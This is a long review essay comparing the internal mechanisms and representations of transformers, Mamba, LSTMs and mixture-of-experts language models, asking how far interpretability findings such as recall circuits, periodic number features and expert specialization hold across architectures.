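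In both studies, Mamba stored the pair one position later than it needed to. Wang and colleagues call this an "off-by-one" pattern and saw early signs of it in a second task, where the model has to work out which of two people received an object. They could not explain the pattern. It is unlikely to be an accident of either experiment, since one team studied small models trained only on recall and the other studied a language model with 130 million weights.

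The two papers agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis. Wang and colleagues emphasize that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm, while Arora and colleagues emphasize that models with similar accuracy can have substantially different mechanisms. Both architectures link the key to the value and later retrieve it, but a transformer needs an attention head in each of two layers, while Mamba can use the two mixing steps within one layer. Olsson and colleagues had found that a one-layer transformer can also learn induction if it has a convolution over two tokens, which means the need for two layers comes from attention rather than from recall itself.

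Mamba can also learn the transformer's version. Related words in ordinary text are often separated, so Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which the gap between a key and its value varies. They generated strings from a random grammar, which gives every string a tree structure, and asked the models about symbols connected in the tree. Mamba did best of the architectures. Without its convolution, it still scored 93.4%, against 92.2% for Based. In this task, restoring the vector at the value brought back the answer, which means that Mamba had learned two-layer induction much like a transformer.

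These results count against the view that a task determines the circuit. On the second task, the same architecture learned one circuit with a convolution and another without it. On the original task, it learned nothing useful without the convolution. Every successful model has to link keys to values somehow, but the circuit it learns depends on which components it has and on details of the task.

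These experiments used small models and artificial data, but there is related evidence from larger language models. In *Understanding the skill gap in recurrent language models* (2025), Bick, Xing and Gu describe a mechanism they call gather-and-aggregate. One head gathers the relevant information from a stretch of text, and another brings it together where the model needs it to answer. They found this mechanism in both transformers and state-space models, concentrated in a few heads. State-space models implement it less sharply, and Bick and colleagues say this is why those models are worse at retrieval. Arora and colleagues suggest that Mamba's ability to learn two-layer induction may help explain such findings.

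### Where the agreement stops

Transformers and state-space models are most alike in their predictions, their simple features and which tokens they represent similarly. They also use the same general procedure to recall a token, but differ in which parts carry out each step and in the overall shape of their representations. For complex features, the evidence is weaker both for similarity and for difference.

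The differences have fairly specific causes in the token mixer, which is the main thing that distinguishes these architectures. Attention layers produce the dominant direction, and Mamba's convolution lets it do recall in one layer. The agreements are harder to explain. They concern the residual stream and the final predictions, where both models have the same kind of backbone and, in most of these experiments, had the same tokenizer and training text. We would expect this pattern whether the backbone, the text or the task caused the agreement.

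Recall is a partial exception, since the models perform the same two steps with different parts. But finding those steps in both architectures is not very surprising, because it is hard to see how a network could recall a value without linking it to its key and then looking it up. The more specific claim that a pair of attention heads carries out these steps is false for Mamba.

Whether an interpretability tool built for transformers also works on Mamba depends on which kind of similarity it relies on. A tool that finds induction heads by their attention patterns won't work, because Mamba has no attention heads. One that reads simple concepts from the residual stream is more likely to work, though it would probably need retraining, because similar features can point in different directions in different models.

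## What happens in recurrent networks that are built less like transformers?

Mamba and Pythia differ mainly in their token mixers, so when they learn the same features, the backbone they share could be the reason. An LSTM can help test this. A plain LSTM has no residual stream, normalization or feed-forward blocks, but researchers can still train it on the same text as a transformer. If it learns the same features, those features don't depend on the backbone.

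### Number features that repeat every ten

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, made this comparison for the way language models represent numbers. (This is a different Fu from the one who led the work on H3.) A language model begins by looking up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The tokenizer in this study gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each number n has an embedding e(n). A Fourier transform can pick out any pattern that repeats as n increases:

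F(ν) = (1/√1000) Σ_n e(n) e^(−2πiνn).

If F is much larger at ν = 1/10 than at nearby frequencies, it has a spike at period 10, which means part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, including Mamba, xLSTM (a modern descendant of the LSTM), word vectors that predate the transformer, and transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The spikes appeared even without a model, when the team replaced each embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A transformer also had the spikes after training on text in which every number was swapped for a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. Few universality claims have such broad support, but this one mostly reflects how often people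 write each number.

A harder test is whether a linear probe can read the remainder of n after division by T from the embedding. For T = 2 this means telling odd from even, and for T = 10 it means finding the last digit. Fu and colleagues scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. They trained models with roughly 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One of these was Gated DeltaNet, which has a linear recurrence in a transformer-like backbone. The scores, in percent, were:

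| Model | Token mixer | κ at period 2 | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear recurrence | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Nonlinear recurrence | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | Nonlinear recurrence | 85 | 39 |

The comparison slightly favors the transformer and Gated DeltaNet because their scores come from training with an optimizer called Muon, whereas the team trained the LSTM with the more common AdamW. When trained with AdamW, the transformer scored 72 at period 10 and Gated DeltaNet scored 70, so the optimizer explains only a small part of the gap.

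### Why a spike is not enough

The plain LSTM's spike at period 10 is larger than the transformer's, yet its probe does no better than guessing. A theorem in the same paper explains how both can be true. Let Φ be the total Fourier power at 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. Sort the N numbers by remainder, and let μ_r be the average embedding of those with remainder r and μ the average of all of them. Then

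Φ/N = (1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖².

Without a spike, all the averages are the same, so a linear probe has no difference to detect. A spike means that the averages differ, but the difference may be small compared with the spread of the numbers around each average.

To prove that a spike can be useless, Fu and colleagues built an example in which each embedding is a single number:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋.

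When T = 10, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. If B is tiny, all the numbers ending in 3, for example, sit close together, and a probe can easily pick them out. If B is more than nine times A, the embeddings line up in counting order, so the last digits repeatedly run from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can only cut this line into ten intervals, so its accuracy on a thousand numbers is at most 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. The spike is equally large in both cases because B shifts all ten averages by the same amount.

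In the plain LSTM, the representations of numbers with the same remainder have 8,569 times as much variance in their widest direction as in their narrowest, and this spread obscures the periodic signal.

Several earlier studies had inferred from Fourier spikes that a model had learned remainders. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, call the wave-like structure of number representations "almost perfectly universal". Their evidence goes beyond spikes, since their probes recover the values of numbers from most layers with high accuracy. But they tested only three families of transformers, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4. They also attribute the consistency of these representations from layer to layer mainly to the residual stream, which is some reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a network without one.

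### Adding residual connections

Fu and colleagues first checked whether the LSTM's depth was the problem, but a 4-layer version did no better than the 12-layer one. Then they added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, so that each layer added its output to its input. The probe's score rose from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10, and the ratio of variances fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

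A critic of universality needs evidence of this sort. In the invented population of a thousand architectures, the link between a residual stream and the property was stipulated, but here the property appeared when someone changed only that component. The result also counts against the idea that the feature requires attention, or the linear recurrence that replaces it in other models, since an LSTM can learn the feature at least in part once it has a residual stream.

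So not every trainable architecture learns linearly separable remainders from ordinary text. Networks with residual connections, which include nearly every language model in use, may well all do so. Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and κ was above 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them, so a survey of released models would have found no exceptions.

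It is less clear whether the claim also holds for every network that models language well. The team compared networks trained on the same data, not networks with the same loss. The plain LSTM's Fourier spectrum closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, which suggests that it learned little about numbers except how common each one is. Deep networks without residual connections are hard to train, and this one may have trained badly. If so, it is a poor language model that lacks the feature, which doesn't contradict a claim restricted to good language models.

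The plain LSTM also lacked normalization and feed-forward blocks, and had 101 million non-embedding weights, compared with the transformer's 189 million. Any of these differences could explain why the residual LSTM still falls short at period 10. Normalization alone might have helped as much as residual connections did. It would also be useful to test the transformer without its residual connections.

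Some separation is also possible without residual connections. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words, has no layers to connect, and it scored 29 at period 10 on the same text. So the experiment shows that residual connections matter a great deal for one feature in one deep LSTM, but other features could behave differently.

A universality claim about this feature would have to specify the text and the tokenizer as well as the architectures. When the team replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, the transformer's score at period 10 fell from 85 to 29. They also trained transformers only on addition. With sums of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, the probes were nearly perfect under both optimizers. With sums small enough for each number to be one token, the learned structure varied with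 the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

### Fixed points in small networks

The LSTM experiment closely examined one feature in a few architectures. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied a wider range of networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained four recurrent architectures (a simple recurrent network, the LSTM and two other gated designs) with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations, this gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks had at most 256 units and nothing like a transformer's backbone, and a linear readout took the answer directly from the state.

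In one task, a network had to keep reporting the latest value from each of three inputs, which occasionally sent a +1 or a −1. When the networks' geometry was compared by how well a linear map could align their states, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. In another task, trained networks with one activation function were on average closer to untrained networks with the same function than to trained networks with the other function.

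They also looked at fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. If F is the update and x* a constant input, a fixed point h* satisfies

h* ≈ F(h*, x*).

In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values. Unstable fixed points between them steered the state from one memory to another. Graphs of each network's fixed points, with arrows for the moves between them, were very similar in all four architectures.

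This agreement is real and doesn't depend on a shared transformer backbone, but the task partly requires it. A network that must hold any of eight memories for an unpredictable time needs roughly eight lasting states. The method was also biased toward agreement, because it could only compare graphs with the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with a different number, which were fewer than 10% of the total but the most likely exceptions. In a third task, where the network had to add up one noisy signal and ignore another, even the arrangement of fixed points clustered by activation function.

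Later studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports a wide range of solutions to each task it examined, and some differences appeared only when the networks had to extrapolate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same loss, although most runs shared one structural feature.

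Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show why ordinary training might hide this variety. Their network receives a pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay τ. The network is linear, with recurrent weights W, input weights b and readout weights c, and it solves the task whenever

cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a single equation for a whole matrix of weights, so it has a vast number of solutions. Gradient descent from small initial weights picks a simple one, in which a single slowly fading pattern of activity holds the value. Networks optimized to use as little activity as possible do something quite different. They pass the signal along a chain of patterns and amplify it shortly before the readout, so no lasting state holds the memory. *Discovering alternative solutions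 beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) also found solutions without the usual fixed points, by penalizing networks for resembling earlier ones.

The shared fixed points found in 2019 may therefore be partly due to gradient descent's preference for small weights. It is hard to say how much, because a signal that peaks at a known time is useful when the delay is fixed but much less useful when the network has to report its memory continuously. The learning rule matters little for claims only about networks trained in the usual way, but it matters more to neuroscientists because brains may be under pressure to save energy.

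### Which language models have similar linguistic profiles?

In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) compared 43 full-sized language models from ten families. They used about 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses, labeled with 12 features such as clause type and verb choice. For each layer of each model, they measured how far apart the sentences' representations were and worked out which features best predicted those distances. For example, if sentences with different clause types tend to be far apart in a layer, clause type is important in that layer. A model's linguistic profile is the importance of every feature in every layer.

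The profiles clustered by family, meaning a set of related releases such as Pythia or Qwen3. Release date was the best predictor of how similar the models' profiles were, followed by family. Knowing whether a model was a transformer, a state-space model or a recurrent network added little to the prediction.

The sample can't support much of a conclusion about recurrent networks, although this result looks like good evidence that architecture hardly matters. Seven of the ten families are transformers, two are versions of Mamba, and the only one classed as recurrent is RWKV-7, a descendant of the model designed to train like a transformer. Every family also belongs to just one architecture class, so family membership already carries most of the information about architecture. Jalouzot and colleagues also left out one Pythia model, partly because its profile did not match those of its neighbors.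 They suspected a faulty checkpoint and may be right, but the exclusion makes the Pythia family look slightly more uniform.

Release date matters, and Jalouzot and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for many choices that change together, such as activation functions, normalization and training data. Models from the same period resemble each other partly because their designers followed the practices of the time, so the 43 models are not 43 independent cases. In one of the paper's examples, a layer of Pythia was closest to a layer of Mamba and farthest from one in Qwen3, although Pythia and Qwen3 are both transformers.

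### Nonlinear recurrence at billions of weights

Large recurrent networks with nonlinear updates would be a better test, and engineers have begun to train them. Danieli and colleagues trained a set that included an LSTM with 7 billion weights and a GRU (a simpler gated network) that reached nearly the same perplexity. These networks differ from transformers in what they can compute. A one-layer LSTM and a one-layer GRU both solved parity, which means deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A one-layer transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 scored 53% and 51%, about chance.

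Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that the diagonal matrices in this LSTM stop its units from exchanging information within the recurrence. Their own design keeps a full matrix and makes the state a matrix too. With H as the state at position i, the update is

Z(i) = tanh(H(i−1)W + k(i)v(i)ᵀ), and
H(i) = f(i)H(i−1) + (1 − f(i))Z(i),

where the vectors k and v and the forget gate f depend on the input. The multiplication by W lets values move between slots of the state, which tracking shuffled cups requires. In a simpler version of that task with three objects, the network trained on sequences of 128 moves and was still at least 99.5% accurate at 512.

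Mishra and colleagues argue that older recurrent networks did poorly on language because their states were too small, not because their updates were nonlinear. They tested their new recurrent layer in models with up to 7 billion weights, mostly alternating it with attention. Replacing one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid model with the new kind brought much of the benefit with little loss of speed, so such layers could spread quickly. They are not subject to the limits on computation that transformers and Mamba share.

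Both projects introduce new token mixers but leave the backbone largely unchanged. The new layer in M²RNN, like the cells of Danieli and colleagues, replaces attention and sits between ordinary feed-forward and normalization layers. The team also added a residual connection around the recurrence because it helped training. M²RNN's block builds on H3's, and the two designs share an author, Dao. If residual connections gave the smaller LSTM its number features, we should expect these large networks to have those features too, and we would learn little from finding them about networks without such a backbone. Both papers also measure performance rather than internal features.

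### Do LSTMs follow the same scaling law?

Scaling exponents offer a comparison that doesn't depend on matching features. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same web text and fitted the best loss L at each amount of compute C with

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one with several components in the style of 2017, and 0.067 for an LSTM. With ten times the compute, the part of the loss that training can remove falls by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM. By the physicists' standard of equal exponents, the two transformers would be close to sharing a class and the LSTM would be outside it.

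The statistical error in these fits is tiny, but there are larger sources of uncertainty. All the models had fewer than 30 million weights. The LSTM had a single layer, and its learning signal ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use 128. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and that similar effort might improve the LSTM's exponent. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects exponents. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the view that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and cites a finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale.

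With an exponent gap this large, an LSTM should be far behind a transformer at 7 billion weights, yet the one Danieli and colleagues trained slightly outperformed their transformer. The two studies used different data and training recipes, so the conflict may not be real. But the large LSTM also had a transformer's backbone, which the small ones lacked, and this suggests that part of the exponent gap comes from the backbone rather than from recurrence. Someone could test this by adding residual connections and feed-forward blocks to the small LSTMs and fitting the exponent again. The test would take little compute, since the final runs by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight GPUs.

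## How much do mixture-of-experts models add to the evidence?

The recurrent models in the last section replace a transformer's token mixer. A mixture of experts keeps the token mixer and replaces the feed-forward block, which is part of the backbone. Most large language models with public weights are now mixtures of experts, so a sample of current models will include many of them. How much they add to the evidence for a universality claim depends on whether the claim is about the feed-forward block.

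### How a mixture routes a token

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard design, in which the router is a single matrix W. For a token with vector x, it computes one score per expert, s = Wx, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j).

Only the k experts with the largest weights run. The layer's output is

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x),

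where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only those k experts.

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The weights are then 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 run. If they output (10, 0) and (0, 10), the layer adds (6.1, 2.2) to the residual stream. Some models first rescale the chosen weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

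Left to itself, a router tends to send almost everything to a few experts, and the others never learn much. Designers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty. The version that Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use is

α N Σ_i f_i P_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of inputs that go to expert i, P_i is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant. With one expert per input, the penalty is α if all the experts get equal use and αN if a single expert gets everything.

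### What a mixture can test

In the formulation used by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, a mixture replaces the feed-forward block of a dense transformer (one without experts) with this weighted sum and changes nothing else. The training recipe is also much the same, apart from the balancing penalty. Engineers sometimes release both dense and mixture versions of one design. For example, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a Gemma 4 model that keeps the family's attention layout but replaces the dense feed-forward blocks with experts.

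A mixture-of-experts layer is more like an ordinary feed-forward block than it looks. A feed-forward block computes Σ_i a_i w_i, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is the vector that neuron writes. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) express a mixture layer as the same sum, with each neuron's term multiplied by the routing weight of its expert. One can therefore think of the layer as a single very wide feed-forward block with its neurons divided into groups, where the router switches off most groups for any given token.

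A mixture differs from a dense transformer in its feed-forward block and its balancing penalty. It is therefore a fair test of claims about feed-forward neurons, such as the claim that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, but a weak test of claims about architectures in general. Finding induction heads in a mixture would add little evidence, because its attention layers work the same way as a dense transformer's. The number features in DeepSeek-V3 are similarly weak evidence, since that model has the residual connections that gave the LSTM those features. It would be more informative if a property of dense transformers disappeared in a mixture, because that property would have to depend on the feed-forward block or the balancing penalty.

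A fair comparison is also difficult because a mixture has two sizes, its total number of weights and the number that are active for each token, and a dense model can match only one of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives an example where the extra weights probably matter. It reports results for small dense and mixture models trained with and without 32-fold repetition of their data. Without repetition, the mixture had a lower loss on C4, a collection of web pages (4.53 against 4.86). With repetition, its loss rose to 6.04, while the dense model's rose only to 5.27. The mixture's training loss was much lower (3.17 against 4.27), which suggests that it had memorized more of the repeated text. A law about repeated data that researchers fitted to dense models could therefore be badly wrong for mixtures.

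### Several features in one neuron

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Sharing causes interference, but this is tolerable when the features rarely occur together.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson studied superposition in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. They compared a dense network with mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and the mixtures packed fewer as the number of experts grew. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other, so dividing the dimensions limits how much features can share them. The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap shrank with more experts. The accuracy comparison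 favored the dense network, because each mixture used only four or five of its 20 dimensions for any one input.

As a feature becomes rarer or more important, a dense toy network switches abruptly between not representing it, representing it in a shared dimension and representing it in a dimension of its own. The same study found that these changes were mostly gradual in mixtures, which this time had the same active size as the dense networks. The networks had only two or three features, so the implications for language models are unclear, but a universality claim about sharp transitions in toy networks would have to exclude mixtures.

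The main evidence for full-sized models comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). The researchers tested 12 released language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, using probes limited to a few neurons at a time. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron is probably fairly specific to the concept. Probes worked better on experts than on dense models of similar active size, and the gap was largest with a single neuron. They also worked better on OLMoE, which has about 7 billion weights and uses 1 billion per token, than on the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't explain the result.

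The design favors the mixtures, though. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, then took the best expert in the best layer. The router had already done part of the sorting, and the mixture got many more attempts than the dense model. The filtering could also have changed the proportion of examples that contain the concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that always answers yes scores 0.95 on F1, the measure they used, which has a maximum of 1. A fairer experiment would split a dense model's neurons into groups, filter the tokens for each group in a similar way, and also keep the best result. I expect this would shrink the gap, but the toy results suggest that some of it is real.

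### Do dense models and mixtures share features?

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared features directly. They trained a five-layer dense transformer and a five-layer mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then fitted a crosscoder to the third layer of both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with a single set of features for two models. Each feature has one shared activation but a separate direction in each model. A feature whose direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other belongs mainly to the first.

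The team classed 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture. That makes 82% of the features shared, but the figure depends heavily on how the team set up the crosscoder. Each feature has a direction in each model, and it counted as shared if the shorter direction was at least 60% as long as the longer one. The scores had no clear gaps to justify that cut-off. The team also required some features to have the same direction in both models, which makes them shared by construction. There was no second dense model trained from another seed, so we don't know how many features would look specific to one model even if the architecture stayed the same.

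Many of the other shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers treat this as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overstates sharing, but it may not be, because networks trained from separate random starts have no common coordinate system, and the same feature could point anywhere. Their conclusion that the mixture's features are more specialized is also doubtful, because the features found only in the mixture fired more often than the shared ones, and one would expect specialized features to fire less often.

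Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured how often two models that differ only in random seed agree on the most likely next token. Two seeds of a mixture with 25 million weights, about 10 million of them active, agreed 66% of the time, and so did two seeds of a dense model of the same active size. Xin did not compare the mixture with the dense model, though this would be easy to add because both learned from the same text with the same tokenizer. Agreement near 66% would mean that routing had little effect on predictions beyond that of a new seed.

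Xin's mixture-of-experts model was much more sensitive to rounding than the dense model. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount changed its final predictions 81% as much as a new seed would, compared with 13% for the dense model. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one receives the token and therefore which one learns from it. The contrast was weaker in a lower-precision number format, where rounding changes altered the dense model's predictions 58% as much as a new seed would.

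### Do experts specialize by topic or by token?

In Xin's runs with one slightly altered weight, 93% of routing decisions ended up differing in at least one of the four chosen experts, although the models performed about equally well. A claim that a particular expert has a particular job may therefore fail for a near-copy of the model. Any universal pattern would have to concern the kind of specialization experts develop.

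Some earlier studies found experts that prefer a subject such as code or biology, while others found that routing mostly depends on the token itself. Zhou and colleagues ranked individual neurons in six mixture-of-experts models by how much each contributed to the layer's output on text from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Chance would give about 6%. Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared only kinds of token that occur in every domain, so topic has an effect beyond vocabulary. Shared tokens still explained part of the overlap between domains.

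Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a simple explanation of why both camps could find support. A router is a linear map, so

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

Two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, so they usually go to many of the same experts. A token's vector mostly reflects the token itself in early layers, but also reflects the context in later ones. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code went to many of the same experts in the first layer, but shared fewer experts in later layers.

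If this is right, specialization comes largely from how the residual stream arranges tokens, and dense transformers have a residual stream too. Similarities in how several mixture-of-experts models specialize may therefore have little to do with routing. The domain-specific neurons that Zhou and colleagues found may also exist in dense models, but all six models they studied were mixtures.

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts have their own form of superposition. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and they grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If every expert had one topic, its features would all fall in one cluster. Instead, each expert's features fell in an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 if the features were assigned at random. Experts therefore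 specialize by topic, but only loosely.

Herbst and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They wrote one-sentence descriptions of what experts do, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and another language model could use most of these to recognize the expert's inputs well. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Herbst and colleagues based each description on the 20 passages where the expert had its largest effect. An expert could have one clear job in those passages and several minor ones elsewhere.

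### One architecture or two?

Researchers disagree on whether a mixture-of-experts model is a separate architecture. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) lists dense transformers, mixtures, RNN-like models and state-space models as different architectures, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) also separates dense, mixture and recurrent models. Fu and colleagues, in work on number representations, classify the mixtures GPT-OSS, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as transformers. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are in structure to GPT-2, from 2019.

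The choice makes a large difference to how varied a sample looks. By late November 2026, Raschka's gallery had 93 language models from that year, of which 71 were mixtures. Some were hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent or convolutional layers. The same 93 models can count as four kinds, two or one:

| What makes two architectures different | Kinds | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Token mixers or feed-forward block | 4 | 51 attention-only mixtures, 20 hybrid mixtures, 14 attention-only dense, 8 hybrid dense |
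| Token mixers | 2 | 65 attention-only, 28 hybrid |
| Whether there is any attention | 1 | 93 with attention |

Someone who finds a property in all 65 attention-only models could say it holds in one architecture, or in two if dense and mixture-of-experts models count separately. Counting two is reasonable for a claim about feed-forward neurons, but I would count one for a claim about attention heads or the residual stream, because both kinds of model use the same design for those parts.

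The number of models also overstates the variety of architectures. Three Kimi releases in the gallery have the same backbone, and a German-English model is a retrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano with the same architecture, so the effective sample size is well below 93. The gallery isn't a random sample either, since Raschka writes in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that he drew the diagrams while working through new model reports.

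Every model in the 2026 set with more than 33 billion weights is a mixture-of-experts model. So a researcher who finds something new at the largest sizes cannot tell from this set whether it comes from scale or from routing.

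## What besides selection could explain the agreement?

Trained networks might agree for reasons unrelated to which architectures engineers kept. They might all be modeling the same world or fitting the same text. They might agree only to the extent that they face the same constraints. The similarity measures might also exaggerate the agreement. To distinguish these explanations from selection, we need to know what each one predicts for architectures that nobody selected.

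### A shared model of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are like those shadows, because both come from the same world. As a network gets better at predicting either, it should come to represent that world.

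Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions. For each item, they found the k = 10 most similar items in each model and measured what fraction of these neighbors the two models shared. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz later used the same measure. The score is 1 if the models share every neighbor, and about 0.01 by chance. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

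A shared architecture can't produce this result by itself. The transformer backbone doesn't place a photograph of a bridge near other photographs of bridges, or its caption near other captions about bridges, so both models must have learned something about the content. But every model compared, including the vision models, was a transformer, so we don't know whether models with other architectures would show the same agreement.

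Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Sixty-one were ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) and 17 were vision transformers. Most of the ResNets were small and trained on a variety of datasets, many of them synthetic, while the transformers included much larger models trained on big collections of real images. The models that did well were therefore probably mostly transformers, which may partly explain why their representations were similar.

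The paper proposes three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. Larger networks can represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to be able to reach the same best solution, even if their architectures differ. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, which narrows the possibilities when several solutions work equally well.

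In a small experiment from *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), convolutional networks that recognized handwritten digits equally well kept different representations, depending on their training history. The experiment used only one easy task, so it doesn't contradict a claim about networks that do many things, but it shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations.

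The bias toward simplicity may be essential to the argument. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies abstract machines with hidden states, as stand-ins for a network's internal model of the world. Two machines can behave identically but have different states. For example, a machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 forever needs two states, but a wasteful version could cycle through four. These machines are still closely related, because the four states merge in pairs into the two. Cifuentes proves that for some behaviors, different machines have no such relationship, even approximately. But linear machines that are as small as possible and behave nearly the same also have nearly the same structure, given a technical condition on the behavior. Nobody has yet found such machines inside a trained network, so it is unclear whether the theorem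 applies to real networks.

The hypothesis covers only systems that perform well on many tasks. Huh and colleagues exclude specialized systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, because a shortcut might serve them better than a model of reality. They predict that a neglected architecture will agree with transformers once it is large and capable enough, though a weak one may differ in any way. They also acknowledge that the hardware lottery and researchers' wish to imitate human performance could contribute to the trend.

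### What the text alone would produce

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealized case. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. It gives each observation a vector, f(a) or f(b), and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors. Up to a constant, the best possible scores are

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

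where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together. The right-hand side measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures would co-occur exactly as often as the matching sentences, and the best image model would have the same inner products as the best text model. The argument doesn't mention architecture at all, except that the model has to be able to reach the optimum.

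Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. But the formula suggests a simpler explanation for why models trained on the same text agree: they learn the same co-occurrence statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work this out for how language models represent time and place.

Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues first explain this for word embeddings, the vectors that methods like word2vec learn from co-occurrence alone. Such methods approximately find the largest eigenvectors of the matrix

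M_ij = log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other. In Wikipedia, the value for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are waves, so month i gets the coordinates

(a₁ cos θ_i, a₁ sin θ_i, a₂ cos 2θ_i, a₂ sin 2θ_i, …), with θ_i = 2πi/12.

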